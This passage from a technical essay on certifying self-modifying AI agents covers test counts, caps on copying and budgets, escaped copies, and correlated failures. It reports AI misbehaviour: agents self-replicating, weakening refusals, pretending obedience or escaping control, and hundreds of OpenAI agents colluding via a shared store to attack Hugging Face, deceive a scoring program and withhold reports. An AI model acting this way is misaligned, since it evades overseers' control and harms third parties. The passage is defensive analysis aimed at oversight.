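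The workflow experiment is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to catch bad changes by reading them, because a reviewer who read the new workflow would probably have approved it. Over 20 rounds, software searched for the best arrangement of steps for programming tasks. It settled on making three independent attempts and selecting among them, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request may well do the most harm.

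When models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, even though the tasks contained nothing obviously harmful. Across eight models, agents that wrote their own tools and reused them behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of test cases. Human programmers also write insecure tools, so that figure is hard to judge on its own. In a second tool experiment, agents considered adopting public software that contained hidden malicious code, and even the model that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time.

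Simple remedies helped but were not enough. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Telling agents to check public software for danger raised the best refusal rate to 69%. Extra safety training after self-training recovered only about three percentage points.

Experience doesn't always make an agent less safe. In the forum study described earlier, the instructions that an OpenClaw agent rewrote made attacks, if anything, less successful. Whether an agent becomes more or less safe depends on what it happens to learn, so a certifier cannot assume that a new version is safe because the previous one was.

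### How many tests a change needs

By the earlier formula, (1 − *p*)^*n*, an agent with a failure rate *p* of about 3/*n* has a 5% chance of passing *n* independent tests. After *n* tests without a failure, the certifier can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A claim of "fewer than 1 failure in 1,000" needs about 3,000 such tests. Even if an agent had solved all 200 tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's longest test, the result would have supported only the claim that its failure rate was below about 1.5%.

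Small risks also add up over a series of changes. If a certifier approves 20 changes and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an undetected fault, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. After 100 changes, it is about 63%.

A certifier can keep the total risk below a fixed limit by making the test stricter for each new proposal. Suppose a version counts as faulty if it mishandles more than 1 invoice in 1,000, and the certifier will accept a 5% chance of ever approving a faulty version. It can set the test for proposal number *k* so that a faulty version has at most a 5% divided by *k*(*k* + 1) chance of passing. That limit is 2.5% for the first proposal, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The limits never add up to more than 5%, because the sum 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + 1/(3×4) and so on never exceeds 1.

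| Proposal | Allowed chance that a faulty version passes | Clean tests needed | Chance that a good version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3,700 | 69% |
| 5th | 0.17% | 6,400 | 53% |
| 20th | 0.012% | 9,000 | 41% |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 12,200 | 29% |

The number of tests grows slowly. The first 20 proposals need about 148,000 tests in total, compared with 60,000 if each had 3,000. But good versions also fail more often. The last column shows that a version that mishandles only 1 invoice in 10,000 is more likely to fail than to pass by the twentieth proposal. The certifier can reduce this problem by allowing one failure and running more tests. About 4,750 tests with at most one failure support the same claim as 3,000 with none.

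The certifier must count every proposal, including those it rejects. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new versions in a run. If an agent submitted 80 faulty versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 98% of the time. The certifier must also use new test invoices each time. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents read the logs of their own failures, which helps them improve but also lets them fit themselves to tests they have already seen.

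Each new version should be tested as a whole against the original limit of 1 failure in 1,000 invoices, not just compared with its predecessor. If every change may raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, 20 changes can raise it by 2 points, or 200 more failures in every 10,000 invoices. Shrinking that allowance in the same way would keep the total increase to 0.1 points, but the twentieth change could then add no more than about 1 failure in 420,000 invoices. Confirming that would take more than a million tests even if none failed, far more than testing against the original limit requires.

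None of these figures covers a fraudster who looks for an untested kind of invoice, so a person still has to read the proposed change and think about how someone might exploit it.

### Handling the invoice agent's request

The reviewer first reads the exact wording of the new instruction, since the agent's summary may leave something out. Software confirms that no other fixed part of the manifest has changed. The reviewer then notices that the 2% tolerance has no upper limit, so the agent would ignore a difference of €100 on a €5,000 invoice. She limits it to 2% or €5, whichever is less. She also looks into the agent's main argument, that employees nearly always release these payments. That could mean that the differences are harmless, or that the employees have stopped looking at them.

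For the trial, the old and new versions process the same incoming invoices for a month, but only the old version can draft payments. The certifier examines every invoice on which the two disagree. Nearly all disagreements should involve small differences in price. If the new version also starts to accept invoices without a purchase order, the rewrite has had a side effect that nobody could have seen in its wording. The certifier also runs the fresh test invoices, including some written by a person trying to cheat the new rule. The tests should include requests the agent ought to refuse, because Shao and colleagues found that refusals can weaken after changes unrelated to safety.

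If the new version passes, one office can use it first. The company keeps the old version ready and decides in advance what will trigger a return to it, such as a single payment outside the tolerance. The agent must have no access to the mechanism that restores the old version. The company also saves the agent's memory before the switch, because restoring the old instructions would not remove notes that the agent wrote under the new ones. A rollback must also cover every copy launched from the new version. It cannot recover money that has already left the account, so the office might hold the affected payments for a few days during the first month.

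To recertify an agent, the certifier tests the whole agent and signs a new manifest with a new hash for the instructions and a new expiry date. The certifier withdraws the old approval once the company no longer needs that version as a fallback. The certifier must also recertify the agent when someone other than the agent changes a fixed part, for example when the model's provider replaces the model with a newer one.

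The agent's memory needs a different arrangement because it changes every day without a request. Once a month, the certifier can test the agent with its current memory, and the company can have a person read any new note containing an instruction to skip a check. The monthly test alone might come too late, since the service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment went wrong within ten rounds.

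## Setting limits on how many copies there may be

Even when every copy matches its template, there may be too many copies. One line in the invoice agent's manifest prevents this by allowing the agent four copies and forbidding those copies from launching their own, so at most five agents run at once. Other agents need a looser rule. A coding agent working on a large program may need its helpers to divide their share of the work again, and the number of agents this can produce depends heavily on what the rule counts.

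### Caps on parents, generations and totals

The simplest cap limits how many copies each parent may launch. On its own it limits very little, because every copy can become a parent too. If each agent launches five copies, the numbers grow quickly:

| Generations of copies | Agents in the last generation | Agents in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | 125 | 156 |
| 4 | 625 | 781 |
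| 5 | 3,125 | 3,906 |

The last row matches the default settings of a real product. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, each agent session can have five active helpers, and helpers can launch further helpers down to a depth of five. Each launching session also has its own default limit of eight simultaneous runs. These settings alone would allow 3,905 helpers at once, though an ordinary computer would presumably stop responding long before that. An operator who lowers the depth to two reduces the maximum to 30.

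A cap on generations limits how long a chain of launches can get, but not how many agents each agent can launch. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts that Claude writes to run many helpers at once. If one script launches 500 helpers, they all belong to the first generation, so a cap of one generation permits them all.

*LCM* (2026), a system for managing the text that agents work with, replaces a depth limit with a rule that each helper must receive strictly less than its parent's whole task. This stops agents from passing an entire job from helper to helper without any of them doing the work. Runaway delegation did not occur in the system's tests. But delegation that is certain to end can still create many agents. If agents keep splitting a list of 500 files in half until each has a single file, the job takes 999 agents. Somebody also has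 to judge whether one task is smaller than another, which is easy for a list of files but hard for a task like "find the bug".

Many of these settings limit only how many agents run at the same moment. Under Codex's default of six threads, a job can still run 120 helpers an hour if each finishes in three minutes. OpenAI warns that raising the depth limit can lead to repeated rounds of launches, and that the cap on threads does not remove the extra cost. The wording of a cap can also be ambiguous. *EffGen* (2026), a research framework for agents that run on small models, has a default depth of three and a maximum of five "concurrent sub-agents". This allows 156 agents to run together if the five applies to each parent, but only six if it applies to the whole job.

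A total budget avoids most of this. For example, the operator allows the first agent 30 launches, and every launch by any of its descendants uses one of them. There can then never be more than 31 agents, whether they form a chain, a single wide row or a tree. The budget helps most when somebody makes a mistake. If an administrator raises the permitted number of generations from two to four, a cap of five copies per parent lets the total rise from 31 to 781. Raising the cap to six as well would allow 1,555. With the total budget, the maximum stays at 31 after both changes.

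The per-parent cap is still useful alongside the total, because without it one confused helper could use all 30 launches and leave none for the rest of the job.

### Sharing a budget without overspending it

The operator can also limit what the copies consume, such as money or computing time, by taking each copy's budget out of its parent's, as in the invoice agent's template. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, applies this rule to spending. In the system by Eisenach and colleagues, the budget a parent lends a child returns to the parent when the child retires. Permission to launch is separate from the budget and has three levels: no launches, only children that end with the call that started them, or children that may outlive it.

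A resource budget limits how much work copies do, but it doesn't directly limit how many there are. A thousand idle copies might use almost no resources until something activates them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings on delegated work, including depth, irreversible effects and computing cost, but none is a limit on the number of agents. A designer concerned about the number of copies should track it as well as spending.

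Shared budgets can also fail in ways that a single agent's budget cannot. If two helpers check the balance at the same moment, both may find room for one more call and make it, which can put them over the limit. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this fault in a program without proper locking, which exceeded its budget in all 30 runs. Three versions that handled simultaneous requests correctly never did. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. His wider catalogue of 110 entries also includes missing features. Of those entries, 11 involve delegation to several agents and 27 involve an agent repeatedly retrying the same thing. These categories are rough, since two people sorting the entries agreed only moderately. Khan searched specifically for overruns, so his figures show that they recur but not how common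 they are.

Lost messages cause a subtler failure. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two workers that are each allotted one payment from a shared budget of two. The second worker makes its payment. The first sends its own, but the reply never arrives, so the controlling software assumes that the worker has failed and returns its allotment to the shared budget. The second worker uses that allotment, and then the first worker's payment goes through after all, making three payments on a budget of two, although each step looked reasonable. A limit on copies can be exceeded in the same way if a slow cloud service starts a copy after the agent has stopped waiting for it and ordered another.

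Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the unit reserved until there is reliable evidence that the action did or did not happen. A timeout does not count as evidence, so some units may stay locked for good. If the network splits in two, the agents on each side can safely spend only what the operator had already assigned to that side. Zhu and Wang prove that this method keeps spending within the budget, assuming, among other things, that every protected action must pass through a gateway. They tested the method with formal models and small database experiments, not with a deployed fleet of agents.

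### When a few copies escape approval

All of these budgets depend on a counter, and any copy that bypasses it is left out of the totals. The damage a few uncounted copies do depends mostly on their reproduction number, the average number of further copies each one makes.

Suppose the operator finds and removes 60% of the unapproved copies every day, and each of the other 40% keeps running and launches one more. Each copy has a 40% chance of leaving two copies the next day (itself and the new one) and otherwise leaves none, so it leaves an average of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. This average is the reproduction number, *R*, if each day counts as a generation and a surviving copy counts as one of its own successors.

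After *n* days, one escaped copy has an expected *R*^*n* successors. The chance that any are left is at most this number, because there is at least one successor whenever any are left. With *R* = 0.8, this chance is at most 11% after 10 days and about 1% after 20, and it keeps falling toward zero, so the lineage is certain to die out eventually. The expected number of copies, summed over all days, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*), which is 5 when *R* = 0.8.

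Escapes vary widely around that average. With these removal rates, 60% end with the first copy, but about 5% lead to more than 20 daily appearances before the lineage ends.

If *R* is exactly 1, the lineage still dies out (unless every copy always makes exactly one further copy), but the expected total number of copies is infinite. If *R* is above 1, there is some chance that the lineage never dies out.

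Now suppose that approved agents produce two new unapproved copies every day. Tomorrow's expected number is 0.8 times today's, plus 2. Starting from nothing, the expected number is 2 on the first day, 3.6 on the second and 4.88 on the third, and it settles where the number lost each day equals the number arriving:

*x* = 0.8*x* + 2, so *x* = 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10.

The operator therefore has about 10 unapproved copies running on average, even though every lineage dies out. The number varies from day to day and could easily be 5 or 15. An operator can reduce the average by letting fewer copies escape or by removing them faster. Halving the escapes reduces it to 5, and halving *R* to 0.4 reduces it to about 3.3. If *R* instead rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the average rises to 40.

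This calculation assumes that the supply of new escapes stays constant. If each approved copy has a 0.2% chance per day of producing an unapproved one, 1,000 approved copies produce the two escapes a day. If the company then expands its approved population by 5% a day, the number of daily escapes grows at the same rate. After 30 days there are about 36 unapproved copies, and after 60 days about 157, with *R* still at 0.8. Someone who examined each lineage separately would miss this growth, because every lineage would be dying out. Capping the approved population therefore also limits the unapproved one, and the operator can enforce the cap without finding any escaped copies.

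### Counting only the copies that can do harm

A designer who wants agents to launch helpers freely can apply the reproduction number only to agents with authority to do something irreversible, such as deploying code. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) separates these from helpers confined to a sandbox, which cannot cause the harm in question. If each agent with authority launches eight sandboxed helpers, and one in ten of those later gains authority, the reproduction number for authority is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the number of helpers can grow rapidly without similar growth in the number of agents with authority.

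This number, *R*, strongly affects the risk. Suppose each agent with authority has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. Wang's formulas give a risk of about 0.5% for the whole family when *R* is 0.8. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare independent events, the risk is about 4.5% at *R* = 1 and at least 31% at *R* = 1.2. Making each agent safer cannot bring the risk below 31% in the last case, because a family that never dies out has unlimited chances to fail. No real family grows forever, so this last figure illustrates a danger and is not a forecast. The risks would also not be independent if all the copies shared a flaw.

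A family of agents can grow far larger than expected, so Wang gives the first agent a fixed budget of risk rather than relying on averages. Its descendants can divide this budget but not duplicate it. A budget of 1% would allow ten approvals if each carried at most a 0.1% chance of disaster. The total risk then stays within 1% however the agents branch.

The 0.1% estimate is hard to get right. Suppose half of all helpers are harmless and the other half carry a 0.2% risk, so that 0.1% is correct on average. If the parent tends to give authority to the helpers with the hardest tasks, and those are the risky ones, the true figure is 0.2% and the family uses up its budget twice as fast as the records show. Each estimate must account for why that helper was chosen. Wang's studies use synthetic data and do not show how well anyone could do this for real agents.

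### Agents that launch one another

When a company runs several kinds of agent, testing each kind separately can hide growth. Suppose a maintenance agent restarts stopped invoice agents, and an invoice agent that has a problem opens a ticket, which starts another maintenance agent. Suppose also that each unapproved copy produces an average of 0.6 successors of its own kind. A tester who counted only these successors would conclude that both kinds die out, because the count leaves out the agents that each kind starts of the other.

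But suppose each copy also leaves 0.6 copies of the other kind. If there are 10 of each at the start, the next generation has 6 + 6 = 12 invoice agents and 12 maintenance agents, and the one after that has 14.4 of each. Both populations grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation, so they are about 38 times as large after 20 generations.

The general method is to write the numbers in a table, with a row for each kind of parent and a column for each kind of offspring:

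| | Invoice agents left | Maintenance agents left |
|---|---|---|
| By one invoice agent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| By one maintenance agent | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Such a table can be treated as a matrix, and the population shrinks in the long run only if the matrix's largest growth factor (its spectral radius) is below 1. When each kind leaves 0.6 of its own, the factor is 0.6 + √(*ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers that each leaves of the other. The company needs to fix only one direction. If it stops invoice tickets from launching maintenance agents, *a* becomes 0, the factor falls back to 0.6, and both kinds die out.

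Cadotte works out more general conditions under which a whole population of reproducing agents stays within a safety limit.

### Selection under a fixed cap

Under a cap on the total number of copies, selection can still favour a variant that more often makes unapproved copies of itself, as in the earlier example of two variants. The number of escapes can then rise while the total stays at the cap.

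Suppose a company keeps 1,000 approved agents running, in two variants. In each generation, 1% of agents of the first variant and 5% of the second launch an unapproved copy. The second variant initially makes up 10% of the population, so the average rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. Agents of the second variant also leave 1.2 times as many approved copies each as agents of the first, perhaps because they finish jobs faster and managers give them more work.

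The ratio of the second variant to the first starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. After 20 generations it has grown by a factor of 1.2^20, or about 38.3, so the ratio is 38.3 to 9 and the second variant makes up 81% of the population. The average has risen to 0.19 × 1% + 0.81 × 5%, or about 4.2%. Escapes have tripled, from 14 per generation to about 42, though the number of copies has never exceeded the cap.

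The right test is therefore a ceiling on each variant, not on the average. If the certifier requires every variant to stay below 2%, for example, the second one fails before it has spread. Starting every new copy from the stored template, without its parent's notes or settings, would also weaken selection.

### How strong a penalty must be

Selection can also help the operator if agents that break the rules leave fewer copies. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), obeying people's requirements reduces the number of copies an agent leaves by a fraction *c*. People penalise a disobedient agent by removing a fraction *π* of its copies, for example by denying it computing resources. If an agent could otherwise leave *m* copies, an obedient one leaves *m*(1 − *c*) and a disobedient one *m*(1 − *π*), so obedient agents become more common whenever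 *π* is greater than *c*. If obeying reduces an agent's copies by 10%, a 5% penalty is too weak and a 20% penalty is enough.

This result assumes that offspring behave as their parents did, that people can tell the two kinds apart without error, and that agents can avoid the penalty only by obeying. It also assumes that there are no rewards for good behaviour and no sudden failures that hit many agents at once.

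Lo and Zhao then let the evaluators make mistakes and add two further types of agent. One pays a cost to look obedient, and the other pays to copy itself outside the channels that people control. A stronger penalty now has a drawback, since it also falls on obedient agents that the evaluators misjudge, while the two evasive types escape it completely. In Lo and Zhao's example, obeying costs 10%, pretending costs 15%, escaping costs 20%, and the evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. The numbers of copies, as fractions of *m*, come out as follows:

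| Penalty | Disobedient | Obedient | Pretending | Escaping | Most successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Disobedient |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Obedient |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretending |

Obedience wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With an error rate of 30% and the same costs, no penalty works under the formulas. With an error rate below about 5.6%, even the maximum penalty does no harm.

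Checking files has an advantage over judging behaviour because comparing hashes produces hardly any errors, so the operator can refuse every mismatched copy. Behavioural monitoring is much less accurate, and deleting every agent that looks suspicious could favour agents that are good at looking innocent. Neither approach stops an agent from copying itself elsewhere, except where it makes doing so harder.

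A lapse in enforcement could quickly undo the effect. If obedient agents leave 5% fewer copies per generation than disobedient ones, and people stop penalising or favouring any agents, the ratio of obedient to disobedient agents falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 generations. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities in the model are hard to estimate.

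### The missing measurements

The same is true of nearly every number in these calculations. There appear to be no published measurements, from agents in actual use, of how often approved agents launch unapproved copies, how many successors those copies leave, or how many of those successors are of a different kind. Nor has anyone reported how much the number of copies differs between variants, or how much complying or evading burdens an agent. The population of agents is also uncertain. Khan notes that nobody has published a representative census of deployed agents.

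Laboratory success rates alone cannot show whether copies would spread, because that also depends on how quickly somebody stops them. In Palisade's experiment, which did not test the speed of the response, an agent using Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in about a third of the runs that it did not refuse. On equally easy targets, a copy stopped after one attempt would have a reproduction number of about 0.33, so the copies would die out. If each copy got four attempts, the number would be about 1.3, and they would spread.

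An operator would need data from many escapes to estimate the reproduction number precisely. Suppose investigators find 20 unapproved copies that left 16 successors in total. The estimate is 0.8, but if successors arise independently and at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.3, so the population could be either dying out or growing. The estimate is also likely to be too low, because the copies investigators never find probably leave the most successors.

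A period without escapes gives only limited reassurance about a larger fleet. If a company runs 100 copies for 30 days without an escape, and would have noticed any, it can be 95% confident that each copy escapes approval less than once in 1,000 days on average. A fleet of 1,000 such copies could still produce about one escape a day. With a reproduction number of 0.8, that would keep about five unapproved copies running.

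## Avoiding the dangers of a population of identical copies

Copying agents exactly from a template leaves little variation for selection to act on, but it also gives every copy the same flaws. Whatever triggers a flaw in one copy may trigger it in all of them, just as a disease that kills one plant in a field of a single crop variety can kill them all. If the certifier approves fewer designs, more agents will share each flaw.

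### How failures add up

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average ten will fail, however similar they are. Similarity affects how far the number strays from that average. If *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between any two of them (0 if their failures are unrelated, 1 if they always fail together), the variance of the number of failures is

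*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent agents. The bracket accounts for each agent's tendency to fail along with the *n* − 1 others. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 3 for this company if the agents fail independently, 32 if *r* is 0.1 and 99 if they always fail together. Even a weak correlation matters because each agent has 999 others to fail along with.

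If the agents fail independently, more than 20 would very rarely fail on the same day. Perfectly correlated agents would all work on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 would fail on the remaining day. An operator who watched the correlated agents for 60 days would have about a 55% chance of seeing no failures, and might conclude that they were safer than independent agents.

The failures of real copies are partly correlated. When copies of an invoice-processing agent work on different invoices, a strange invoice normally misleads only the copy that receives it. Their failures become correlated when they all encounter the same thing, such as a new version of the accounting software or a fraudster who tries the same trick on every office. The correlation therefore depends on the agents' surroundings as well as on their template.

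Correlated losses among agents can greatly increase the reserves a firm needs, even when the correlation is far from perfect. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the reserve a firm would need per agent to cover its losses in 99% of cases. A single agent requires $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, good results from some offset losses from others, and the figure falls to $153 each. If the 256 agents share one base model, it falls only to $782. The losses are assumed, so the roughly fivefold difference between the two fleets is more informative than the dollar amounts.

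The best-known case of such a failure in ordinary software occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon product and Windows computers that installed it crashed. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks had to stop work because so many of them relied on the same product. Macs and Linux machines running Falcon kept working.

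The fault was in a data file that specified what the program should look for. Customers could choose to delay new versions of the program, but these data files went to every customer at once. A template has a similar gap if it fixes the harness exactly but lets a central service update every copy's supplier table overnight. The operator should send such updates to a few copies first, even when the template allows them without a new approval.

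A shared flaw can also outlast the agents in the work they produce. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that programmers who rely on the same coding assistants may receive similar code, leaving similar vulnerabilities in the software of several large companies. Replacing the assistants would not remove the vulnerabilities from code they had already written.

### When everyone relies on the same judgement

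A monoculture can do harm without any sudden shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies a mathematical model of organisations that screen applicants, such as employers. It proves that when they all adopt the same algorithm, their decisions as a group can get worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before.

Suppose an agent catches 95% of fraudulent invoices. If a second copy makes the same mistakes, the pair still misses 5%. Two different agents that each catch only 90%, but whose mistakes are independent, together miss 1%. The more accurate design is the better choice for a company that uses one agent, but two copies of it miss more fraud than the two less accurate agents.

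When decision-makers make the same mistakes, the people they judge can be rejected everywhere. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, calls this outcome homogenization and tests whether sharing components produces it. Sharing training data reliably made it worse, while sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. Only testing can therefore show whether two templates built on the same weights differ more in practice than their common origin suggests, or hardly at all.

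*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market with real résumés. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If 20 employers had chosen independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all 20 used one model with the same job description, 75% would receive none, because every employer would interview the same people.

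That comparison makes agreement look worse than it is. Twenty employers with perfect judgement would also interview the same 25% of applicants and reject the rest. The harm comes from all the employers mistakenly rejecting the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) likewise cautions against condemning monoculture through a quick analogy with agriculture. Some applicants may even benefit. In a model by Peng and Garg that Kim and colleagues describe, applicants do better on average when employers share an algorithm, because those it favours can choose among several offers. But according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), the same work found that results become much more variable for the applicants most at risk.

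### How alike the mistakes of language models are

Copies of one model do not make exactly the same mistakes, because their output is partly random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on questions about common misconceptions and recorded which questions each run got wrong. The errors of two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for runs of two different models.

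Dividing *n* by the bracket in the variance formula gives the effective number of independent agents, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. At a correlation of 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and adding more copies can't raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 1.5. Begin and colleagues let copies of one model bet against each other on the answers. One copy alone was right 70% of the time, ten copies 68%, and forty copies 70%. A company that has several copies of its invoice agent vote on a doubtful invoice would gain very little.

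Copies can be made somewhat less alike without changing their weights. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Making the output more random reduced the correlation further, but at the most extreme setting accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. A template could fix the weights and tools and let the role vary among a few tested options.

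Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Some of these errors may really be differences of opinion, since people also disagreed about many of the items, but the result was similar when the models had to choose the better of two answers.

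More capable models seem to be more alike. Kim and colleagues examined several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, but it also rose with accuracy after allowing for those factors. A buyer who chose both Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 for diversity would have gained none, because they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

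*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same tendency in much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Because the models made few errors on the 400 questions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.68. Among the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40).

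Other measurements do show an advantage for mixing model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. The correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, but the 21 combinations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

Hossain and colleagues found much more independence between strong and weak models. The errors of a leading model and a small one with published weights correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so adding independent agents is useful only if they are also good enough at the job.

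Nobody has settled why separately built models fail in similar ways. Begin and colleagues blame preference training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, this step alone raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80. But when Hossain and colleagues tried a related form of training on three small models, the correlation fell slightly. Overlapping training data is another likely cause, given Bommasani's results.

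Agents also share parts other than the model. For example, the fault that let OpenClaw's helpers inherit too much memory was in the harness, so it was present whichever model they used. If one certifier puts every template through the same tests, the approved templates can all share flaws those tests miss.

### When copies work together

Copies can fail in the same way without any contact between them. They can also influence one another, and that danger needs different remedies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), on agents in financial markets, uses two terms that economists apply to banks. Common exposure means one shock hits many institutions at once, while contagion means trouble in one institution spreads to others through the links between them.

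In July 2026, contact between copies of OpenAI agents led to an attack on Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Some found that they could leave messages in a software store they all used, and over the next few days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly because they hoped to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

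Most of the agents were copies of one model. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. GPT-5.6 Sol had a larger share, about 10%, of the agents whose use of the message board METR could trace (122 of 1,196). Its agents may have been less willing to join the attack, or they may only have had less time or arrived at a different stage.

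The evidence does not show that the agents cooperated because they were copies. Two models took part, and nobody ran the same test with a more varied population. The agents also shared similar tasks and access to the same message board, and most of them wanted to deceive the same scoring program. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain much of the behaviour. The scope that METR and OpenAI had agreed for the investigation did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

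METR offers one hint that similarity helped. Agents often understood messages so terse that they should have been hard to follow, possibly because the sender and the reader were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But the agents did not all act alike. At least one recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset.

Shared error and coordination both contributed. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a program that they believed would read the records of their work to check for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. They had taken this belief from the same published paper and repeated it to one another. Coordination let the agents use one another's discoveries. One agent found working passwords for Hugging Face and posted them, and a day later hundreds of others were using its method of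 breaking in. Some agents also ruined their own chances in the test to gain information for the group. METR judges that the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

Varied designs protect against shared errors but may do nothing to prevent this kind of coordination. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past some barrier. If the agents are so alike that they all find it or all miss it, the chance that at least one finds it is 0.1%. If their chances are independent, it is about 63%. When the agents can share what they find, one success is enough for all of them, so variety makes the outcome much worse in this case.

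The way to stop copies from coordinating is to control the channels between them. OpenAI's agents needed only a place where one could write and another could read, not an email or chat program. If copies of the invoice agent can see one another's draft payments, the reference line on a payment is enough. A template should therefore list every place that two copies can both reach and specify what they may write there. Limits on copying would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI itself had launched the agents involved.

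A certifier who tests one copy at a time will not see such behaviour. Reid and colleagues point out that interacting agents can cause failures beyond the controls of any single organisation. Before approving a template for a large fleet, the certifier could run, say, 100 copies together in a sandbox, give some of them an impossible task and see whether they start to communicate.

An operator also should not rely on copies to report one another. In about 1,300 records, METR found at most six cases in which an agent considered whether to alert a person, and none did so. METR faced the same difficulty in its own analysis. There was too much for people to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies but says it could not rule them out. A company that has one agent supervise another should at least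 use a different template for the supervisor. Even then, it should not treat the supervisor's approval as fully independent, because leading models are so correlated.

### One template or five

Uniformity has advantages. The certifier can examine one design thoroughly. Because *n* tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, 15,000 such tests of one template support a limit of 0.02%. Splitting those tests evenly among five templates gives 3,000 tests of each, which support a limit of only 0.1% per template. Staff can also learn how one design fails, and one repair fixes a flaw in every copy.

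The last advantage holds only if the copies can still receive the repair. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed could not download anything, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The mechanism that repairs or stops agents should not depend on the agents working properly.

As a simple case, suppose a company divides its agents equally among its templates, and each template has a 1% chance of a flaw that disables all its copies.

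| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least a fifth | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 1% | 1% |
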